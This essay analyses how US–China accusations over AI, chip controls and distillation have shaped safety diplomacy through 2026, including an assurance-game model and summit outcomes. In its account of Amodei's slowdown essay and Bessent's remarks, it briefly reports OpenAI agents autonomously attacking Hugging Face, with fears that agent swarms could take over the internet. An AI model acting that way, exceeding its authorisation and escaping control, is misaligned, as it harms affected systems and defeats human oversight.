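Technology companies have long cited competition with China as an argument against regulation. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones lost the protection of fair use. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws also cited China that year, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

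Trump has used the argument against people who want to limit data centre construction or slow AI development, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). State lawmakers have still been introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of complaints about electricity costs, water and noise.

Bessent made the strongest version of the claim at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he ranked a Chinese lead as a bigger risk than safety or job losses. If he is right, any safety rule that slows American developers adds to the greatest danger. Bessent also said that China was willing to discuss AI only "because we are ahead". Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry had given a different reason in May, saying that the two leading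 AI powers needed to work together. Bessent's explanation is difficult to test because China has been behind throughout the two governments' AI talks.

Bessent may have improvised the remark, since it isn't in the speech the Treasury published, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*. That text lists AI as one of several "sources of national power", including shipbuilding and pharmaceuticals. But by September he was starker, telling an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI.

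Supporters of chip controls start from the same fear and want more government intervention. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling American AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In July Anthropic called for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Nvidia's supporters conclude the opposite, that America can best stay ahead by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

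### A slowdown that preserves the lead

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for Washington to make sure that China did not catch up while they did.

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January that a slowdown was practically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

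*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei believed that these measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

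Amodei had explained how the two halves fit together in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its models safe and still be ahead. If the countries were level, it would have to worry about being overtaken and about unsafe Chinese models at the same time. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

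The reasoning is coherent for the country in front, but only one country can be in front. A Chinese official who accepted it would conclude that China needed to get ahead before it could take the time to be careful. Even if Beijing agreed about the dangers of AI, it would have little reason to accept a plan that keeps it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

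Critics in the West made the opposite objection, that a slowdown would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is one example. Anyone proposing a slowdown in Washington will face this objection, so Amodei needed an answer to it whatever he thought of China.

Anthropic's commercial interests explain only part of the essay. The chip restrictions would handicap its Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, but slowing its own development could be expensive. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first unilateral one by any AI laboratory, though a modest one. Amodei's fear of Chinese power also seems sincere. In a January essay, he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", but he also named AI companies as a serious risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone concerned only with Anthropic's valuation could have left out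 the risk from AI companies.

### How Chinese officials and scholars read calls to slow down

China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, Stan reports. In a less specific response, the foreign ministry's Guo said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In an editorial, the Global Times dismissed the safety argument as cover for a "Cold War playbook", The Straits Times reports in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

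Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Trump had already played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But Beijing had reason to take the post's trade proposals seriously. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips abroad, which was one of Amodei's requests. He may not have caused the rule, since members of Congress had also been pressing for action.

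Some of the Chinese criticism was more careful. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to hold the country back. It is hard to win a rival's trust for a joint slowdown while announcing that you mean to widen your lead, though Amodei could reply that governments often negotiate from strength and that American controls might persuade Beijing to accept limits. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, although he still expected some cooperation on common interests. Global Times reports that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei was trying to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.

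*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Chinese opinion. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and opinion polls carefully but expect to find a coordinated plot against China. They therefore underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs, and how much those Americans disagree with each other. When she explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese acquaintance with years of experience around AI, he was baffled that it could be so simple.

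Zhang finds Chinese engineers angrier than the analysts, perhaps because the engineers used to feel closer to their American counterparts. She describes a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu also expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same models anyway, which left him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei gave much the same reason in January for thinking a slowdown was impossible.

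The comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, but people who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers. DeepSeek did not endorse the post.

### Containment in Chinese arguments

Beijing invokes American containment at home much as Washington invokes the Chinese threat. Jinghan Zeng argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local officials, companies, scholars and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness make these groups receptive. Zeng also warns that this language could hinder China's own aims for AI by making foreigners warier of working with Chinese institutions.

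American controls have given this message much more force. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed self-reliance in AI, including in chips and basic software, officials could point to years of chip bans. But the controls can't be the original reason for the policy. In July 2017, five years before the first American rule on advanced AI chips, China's national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030.

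Chinese scholars sometimes use terms from securitisation theory in their complaints. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses Washington of "pan-securitization", meaning it turns ordinary commercial questions into security ones. The article attributes this partly to American companies' fear for their enormous investments. The term fits part of the distillation dispute, but it would also fit Beijing's ban on Meta's purchase of Manus.

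The Fudan article's remedy is for "Global South countries, including China" to build their own computing power, data and models. Counting China among the developing countries makes American controls look like a threat to all of them. Premier Li Qiang had made a similar appeal in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. During the dispute over Kimi K3 a year later, the commerce ministry complained of "AI hegemonism", according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

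The appeal has some substance. A company in Kenya or Indonesia can download a strong Chinese model for free, while American chip licences now affect Indonesia directly. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States was among its more than 140 co-sponsors, so the subject doesn't have to divide the two governments. But China's draft export controls would let Beijing decide which countries get some of its best unpublished technology, and on what terms.

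Washington is competing for the same audience. In his published speech in June, Bessent warned that countries that don't help write the rules of the next economy will have to answer to those that do. He feared that authoritarian governments would write those rules, while the Fudan scholars object to security "red lines" drawn by one country.

### Studies of language and public opinion

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. It could discourage the cooperation that safety needs, and it might start a real race in which developers cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and argued that American belief in such a race could help create one.

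Chinese developers have come much closer to the frontier since then, and Liu's post shows that at least one of their researchers feels he is in an arms race. Both facts fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about a self-fulfilling belief, but they would also fit a race that was real from the start.

The number of English-language articles that framed AI as a competition rose, but their share of AI coverage fell because other coverage grew faster. Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University reported this in *Mainframes* (2020), after analysing more than 4,000 articles about AI published over seven years. The study covers neither the Chinese-language press nor the period of the chip controls.

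*Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, provides the best experimental evidence on how the two publics react. They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found that people in both countries showed the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other country's point of view. It helped less than scholars had assumed and could backfire, because people who imagine a rival's perspective may find more to fear. The experiments were not about AI, but they give some reason to doubt that better explanations from either government would ease tensions much.

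American surveys suggest that the public is less committed to an AI race with China than politicians are. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so people did not see the policies as alternatives. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in AI, surveyed about 3,100 adults. Eighty per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

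Comparable Chinese evidence is scarce. In 2024 the pollster Ipsos found that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and the question wasn't about the United States. Still, the result suggests that an American warning about the dangers of AI would sound stranger in China than in the United States, which may make Chinese listeners more likely to suspect an ulterior motive.

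### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Real misconduct can't explain every accusation, because the strength of a charge often doesn't match the evidence for it. Bessent blamed a Chinese model for the attack on French supermarkets without naming the model, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over back doors that it has not publicly shown to exist. But a theory that ignored misconduct would explain even less, since somebody did use Claude for a large spying campaign, and Chinese researchers have described in their own papers training on American models' outputs.

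Bargaining explains the timing of some charges. In September 2026 the formal accusation of distillation came about two weeks before Xi's visit, and *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) linked Bessent's warnings to the talks. A week later Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The July dispute fits less well, because it followed the release of Kimi K3 and the next summit was two months away. The charges also continued after a successful meeting, with Bessent again calling Chinese models dangerous the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two presidents met three times in about six months, so almost any accusation in that period came fairly soon before or after a summit.

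Company pressure is easiest to see in the distillation dispute, where the White House adopted a complaint that Anthropic had already made. It is less useful as a general theory because companies want different things, so any prediction would require knowing in advance which company would win. Anthropic lobbied for tighter chip controls while Nvidia lobbied against them, and Washington has given each part of what it wanted.

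Securitisation has worked better on foreign trade than on American domestic politics. Two very different administrations and both parties in Congress have accepted exceptional limits on chip sales. But the same warnings about China have not saved the moratorium on state AI laws, stopped states from restricting data centres or produced a ban on Chinese models. The effect of Chinese officials' language is harder to judge, because the public has few chances to reject it.

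Securitisation and the security dilemma are the hardest to tell apart, because a frightened official and a manipulative one may give the same speech. Officials' private remarks are a better guide, though the little that is known about them comes from anonymous sources. American and Chinese officials who met in Chengdu were noticeably milder about distillation than their governments were in public, which suggests that some of the public anger was for show. Chinese officials seem to have been as worried about Mythos in private as they were at the United Nations.

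## Has mutual accusation prevented agreement on AI safety?

The United States and China have kept talking about AI while accusing each other, and in September 2026 they agreed on a continuing dialogue and a communication line for warning each other about incidents. Each of their agreements since 2024 came within weeks of a new accusation or trade control. But none of these agreements limits the AI models either country may develop. Distrust is probably one reason, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Washington's wish to stay ahead and Beijing's wish to catch up.

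### When does restraint pay?

Robert Jervis used an old story about hunters to explain why two states may fail to show restraint even when both would gain from it. The hunters can catch a deer if everyone stays in position, but a hunter who sees a rabbit may chase it if he doubts that the others will stay. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate but needs assurance that the others will too.

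Suppose two governments each choose between letting their AI developers race and restraining them, for instance by making them test a dangerous model before they build the next one. The invented payoffs below show how well one government does in each case.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint earns 4p on average, since restraining alone earns nothing. Racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint therefore pays only if

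4p ≥ p + 2, so p ≥ 2/3

A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back would still race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

Suppose that inspectors could catch a cheating rival early enough for the government to respond. Restraining alone would still be bad, but its payoff might rise from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from restraint would then be 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, and the threshold would fall to 1/2. The same government, still putting the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent, would now choose restraint.

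Accusations matter here if they change p. Say the government starts at 0.6, and expects an accusation from 80 per cent of rivals that would restrain and 90 per cent of those that would race. After hearing one, it should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.84 ≈ 0.57

An accusation hardly changes the government's estimate, because almost every rival makes accusations. A concession that requires a real sacrifice changes it much more. If 50 per cent of restrainers but only 10 per cent of racers would make such a concession, seeing one raises the estimate to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 0.88, well above both thresholds.

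Accusations can still add up. If each were independent evidence, four accusations would lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.48, too low to justify restraint even with inspectors. After one concession, it would take twelve accusations to bring the estimate back below two-thirds. In practice they are not independent, since a listener learns little from a tenth complaint about distillation after hearing nine. If the rival could have made a concession and didn't, that is also evidence, and it lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.45, about as much as five independent accusations would.

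The model leaves out a good deal, and its payoffs may be in the wrong order, since Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins". If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust would make no difference. The rival is also making the same calculation, so two governments that both start at 0.6 would race, although each would prefer mutual restraint. In the model, an accusation is only evidence of the rival's intentions, but it may also be a true report of what somebody has done.

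Concessions can be ambiguous too. In an essay, Amodei offered to slow Anthropic's development but also asked for tighter chip controls. China's commerce ministry treated the whole essay as proof of American hegemony.

Restraint can also be partial. A government that joins a hotline loses almost nothing if the other side ignores it. If taking part alone were worth 1.9 instead of 0, a 9 per cent chance that the rival would cooperate would be enough to justify joining. Distrustful governments are therefore likely to agree on hotlines long before they agree on limits.

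### The cyber precedent

An accusation once stopped the two governments from talking about technology. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, to steal commercial secrets. Beijing called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues that had first met less than a year earlier. It also accused Washington of hypocrisy, an easy accusation to make after Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying.

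Sixteen months later, after American pressure had grown, the two presidents reached an agreement on the subject of the charges. In April 2015, President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. That summer, officials linked China to the theft of millions of American government personnel records, and the press reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. About two weeks before his state visit to Washington, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

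On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The agreement did not forbid ordinary espionage, so it would not have covered the theft of the personnel records. Beijing could also accept it without admitting to any past theft.

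The security company FireEye reported a large fall in Chinese hacking in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it thought were based in China. The number of active intrusions per month fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi's agreement.

The agreement may have helped to keep the figure low, but it can't have started the decline. The timing fits the indictment better. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which may have ended some hacking that officers did for private profit. Some of the work probably moved from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected.

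Any improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, and the next month the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign against technology companies. By then, the two countries were also fighting a trade war.

The episode suggests that accusations can interrupt talks and still contribute to an agreement, especially when a government backs them with a credible threat and a summit gives both sides a deadline. An AI agreement would probably be harder to verify. Companies could look for intruders in their own networks, but outsiders might not notice if a laboratory broke a promise about how it trained a model.

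### From Geneva to Lima

After the two sides exchanged complaints in Geneva in May 2024, they never held a second round of those talks, though officials were still discussing one when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August. By then Biden had abandoned his campaign for re-election, and Beijing had little reason to start a long negotiation with an administration that had five months left. There is no public evidence that the accusations in Geneva prevented another round.

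Biden and Xi did reach one agreement on AI. At a meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The US Treasury had issued a rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing less than three weeks before the meeting, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again about two weeks after it.

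Both governments gave up very little in the Lima statement, since neither seems to have wanted an AI system to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022, which also covered the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement does not cover an AI system that gives a president a false warning of incoming missiles, and it has no means of verification.

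China's position had still changed slightly. In early May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, and neither did so at the time. In November Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons, even though China had suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### The gap in 2025

The two governments appear to have held no official talks on AI risk in 2025. Accusations over AI were growing, as OpenAI voiced suspicions about DeepSeek in January and the Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia in July. But the new Trump administration also had little interest in discussing safety with anyone. At the AI summit in Paris in February, China signed the final declaration but the United States did not. Vice-President JD Vance complained there of excessive regulation and warned other countries against working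 with authoritarian governments on AI.

By April 2025 the two countries had raised tariffs on most of each other's goods above 100 per cent, but officials began a series of trade talks in May, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October. The two sides could have discussed AI safety at any of these meetings, but they spent them mostly on tariffs, rare earths and chips. They seem to have given AI safety a low priority rather than refused to discuss it, although mutual suspicion may have helped to keep it off the agenda.

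### Three summits in 2026

In both 2024 and 2026, agreements and accusations came close together. The table lists each agreement with some of the accusations and controls that came just before it.

| Meeting | Preceding weeks | AI outcome in both governments' accounts | AI outcome in the American account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | US limits on investment in Chinese AI (28 October) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None of note |
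| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | White House charge of industrial-scale distillation (23 April); Chinese complaint about Mythos at the UN (4 May) | No detailed agreement, though the leaders revived the idea of talks | None of note |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies (8 September); Beijing rejects the charge (9 September) | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" |
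| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | US chip rule (16 November); Beijing threatens countermeasures (17 November) | A general wish to cooperate | Humans to take part in military decisions that use AI |

The weeks before the Beijing summit were particularly tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on three Chinese companies whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, and on refineries that bought Iranian oil. It also mentions the distillation memo and a California mayor's prosecution as an illegal Chinese agent, which became public two days before Trump landed.

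The summit went ahead, but AI was not among its main results. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, listed aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. A Chinese academic account from Fudan University (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Both accounts could be fair, since the leaders seem to have agreed to talk about AI without settling which issues to discuss.

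Officials started the dialogue in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to hold talks in Washington. After meeting vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the two leading AI powers needed to become less opaque to each other. China's official account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered the subject in one sentence and gave no details.

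Unlike the Geneva talks, the new talks are part of the two countries' trade consultations, which means AI safety is discussed on a regular schedule. The officials discussing it also bargain over tariffs and rare earths at the same meetings, so either government could try to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

When the leaders met in Washington, their governments issued nearly matching statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and each describes a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News reported that the two sides had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Beijing's comments two days later, in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), sounded more enthusiastic than those it had made in New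 York.

The texts differed in two places. Washington promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November". Washington also called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed on the term, but Beijing kept calling it the AI Dialogue. This disagreement suggests some caution about outcomes that only one government has announced, though the name itself matters little.

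### The Shenzhen accord on military AI

That caution applies to Bessent's claim about the Shenzhen meeting. The day after it, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

China does not appear to have confirmed an agreement on military AI. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. He had used almost the same words at the Shanghai conference in July, so his remarks are poor evidence of a new agreement. The account does not mention military decisions, but it reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

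Bessent may well be right. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said in March that humans should remain in charge of military AI, and a government can accept a point privately without including it in a press release. But AsiaOne quoted Bessent describing the accord in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

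These are different promises. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would probably break the first but not the others. If the rule applies only to the start of a major operation, a commander could approve an attack and leave every later choice to software. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the accord would work.

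The Lima statement is the stronger commitment for now, despite its narrow subject, because both governments published it. The Shenzhen accord could become more important if Beijing confirms it, since armies are much more likely to use AI in conventional war than to let it launch nuclear weapons.

### Did the November round take place?

Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials had raised expectations of a working session on AI there. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in the city in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to Hong Kong outlet Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state hackers.

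Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping decisions under human control. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the event. In the remarks reported in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie hoped for wider cooperation in trade and technology but did not address Bessent's agenda.

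A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither appears to have announced since then that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI during an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen, with Bessent among the American party. Washington may count that as the promised exchange, though it differs from a session in which specialists compare safety tests.

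Silence is only weak evidence that no such session took place, since officials could have met quietly. Still, the Chinese commerce ministry was announcing less newsworthy meetings than AI talks at the time. On 19 November it disclosed that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier and that a working group on agriculture would follow soon, Ng reports.

If the round was delayed, the chip rule is an obvious possible cause, because it came out three days before the summit. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule but did not publicly cancel or postpone any AI talks. The presidents also had a crowded agenda that included Iran, trade and Taiwan. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce between their countries lasts until 10 January 2027.

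### Blocked, delayed, narrowed or encouraged?

Accusations over AI have not visibly blocked talks. Beijing has suspended talks with Washington several times, including over the hacking indictment in 2014 and over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, and it usually says so openly. No dispute about distillation, chips or Mythos has led to a suspension. In July 2026, the month of the quarrel over Kimi K3, He Lifeng used a video call with Bessent to complain about recent American trade curbs, according to a headline in the Global Times.

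The Shenzhen summit was a harder test because it followed both the chip rule and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the matter. Xi's sharpest reported warning was about Taiwan, over which he urged Washington to avoid "major setbacks" in relations. Judging by past events, a crisis over Taiwan would endanger the AI dialogue more than another distillation charge would.

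It is harder to say whether accusations delayed agreement. Twenty-eight months passed between the talks in Geneva and those in New York. An American election, a change of policy and a tariff war took up much of that time, and any of them could have caused a long gap even without AI disputes. The November round may also have been delayed, but no official has confirmed a delay or given a reason for one.

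Distrust has probably done more to narrow the agenda. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because, he says, slowing down would help China catch up. In the assurance game, this is the fear of being the only side to show restraint. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to adopt new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

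The accusations may hinder even modest technical cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that the countries might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could get in the way, EconoTimes reports. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so its officials would have good reason to hesitate before explaining how they test one. Beijing might hesitate to describe a weakness in Chinese models because American officials could cite it as evidence that Chinese AI is dangerous.

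The narrow agenda may also have causes other than mutual accusation. The United States trusts Britain and Japan far more than China, yet it has no treaty with either that limits frontier models. The Trump administration has also been unenthusiastic about binding AI rules at home, so greater trust in Beijing would not by itself have persuaded Trump to accept limits he did not want.

The two governments have also made few concessions that would reassure each other about safety. Washington resumed some chip sales and Beijing paused its controls on rare earths, but both did so as part of trade deals, which are weak evidence of how either government would treat a dangerous model. If the assurance game roughly describes their situation, the lack of safety measures that require sacrifice should worry each side more than further hostile statements.

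Accusations clearly contributed to the 2015 agreement, when Beijing wanted to avoid sanctions, and they may have encouraged talks again in 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, describes Beijing as hoping in May to prevent new tariffs and export controls, which would have given it a reason to keep talking. But if Beijing wanted the AI dialogue to prevent new controls, it has not succeeded, since the November rule came less than two months after the Washington summit.

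Fear of the technology seems to put more pressure on the two governments to talk than their accusations do. Bessent repeatedly mentioned the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and he blamed OpenAI's managers for the attack, not China. But Trump and Xi had revived the idea of talks in May, two months before the attack. By then both governments knew about Mythos. China had complained about it at the United Nations ten days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The complaint was an accusation, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to want regular talks with Washington about such models.

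## What kinds of safety cooperation can work between governments that distrust each other?

The two governments can already warn each other about accidents and compare how they test models, because neither activity reveals much sensitive information. Limits on what either country may build are a long way off, since they would require intrusive inspections and equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. But even accident warnings require some agreement on which events count as dangerous, and the two governments mean different things by AI safety.

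### Two meanings of AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. English-speaking researchers usually use "AI safety" for accidents and unintended behavior by AI systems, and "AI security" for threats from hackers, spies and hostile states. A Chinese official who mentions AI *anquan* may mean either, and may also mean the security of Communist Party rule.

Translators can therefore produce matching sentences that commit the two governments to different things. Beijing seems aware of the problem. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, a state broadcaster's commentary account set out Beijing's conditions before the September 2026 talks, including that the two sides define terms jointly.

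The Cyberspace Administration's AI safety framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers both safety and security, as the Chinese word anquan does. It includes faults in the technology, such as unreliable answers and poisoned training data, and harms from its use, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and the spread of false information. The revised version puts more emphasis on loss of control and open-source models, and adds social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

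Washington has moved towards a narrower definition of AI safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on foreign AI systems and on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. Beijing makes a similar complaint about American chip controls. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the current policy as "safe acceleration". He told Axios that AI executives who feared losing control of their models "should slow down".

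Officials in both countries still worry about many of the same things:

| Risk | Chinese concern | American concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | American models such as Mythos could find flaws in Chinese infrastructure | Chinese hackers, or criminals with Chinese open-weight models, could attack American networks |
| Biological weapons | The Cyberspace Administration's framework warns that AI could spread dangerous knowledge | Bessent raised the danger from non-state groups in his talks with He Lifeng |
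| Loss of control | Xi wants AI to remain under human control | Bessent also raised uncontrolled agents with He |
| Military decisions | The defence ministry wants humans in charge of military AI | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on this in Shenzhen |

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim, Kristy Loke and colleagues, compares more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages. It finds moderate or strong overlap in several areas, including concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. These are good topics for a first meeting, since neither side has to accuse the other of anything. But governments and companies write such documents for the public, and two documents can agree on "reliability" while referring to quite different systems.

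The two governments' most urgent common interest is stopping attackers who work for neither of them. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the delegations at the Beijing summit in May planned a protocol of best practices for this purpose. The protocol would be hard to write without reopening the dispute over open-weight models. Bessent told Axios that some Chinese models were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails and could go "anywhere in the world". A protocol that addressed his concern would restrict the open releases that Beijing promotes as a sign of good faith.

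*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a modest step on military AI that builds on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun would instead break those systems into separate steps, identify the risk in each and look for red lines both sides could accept.

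### Who should write the rules?

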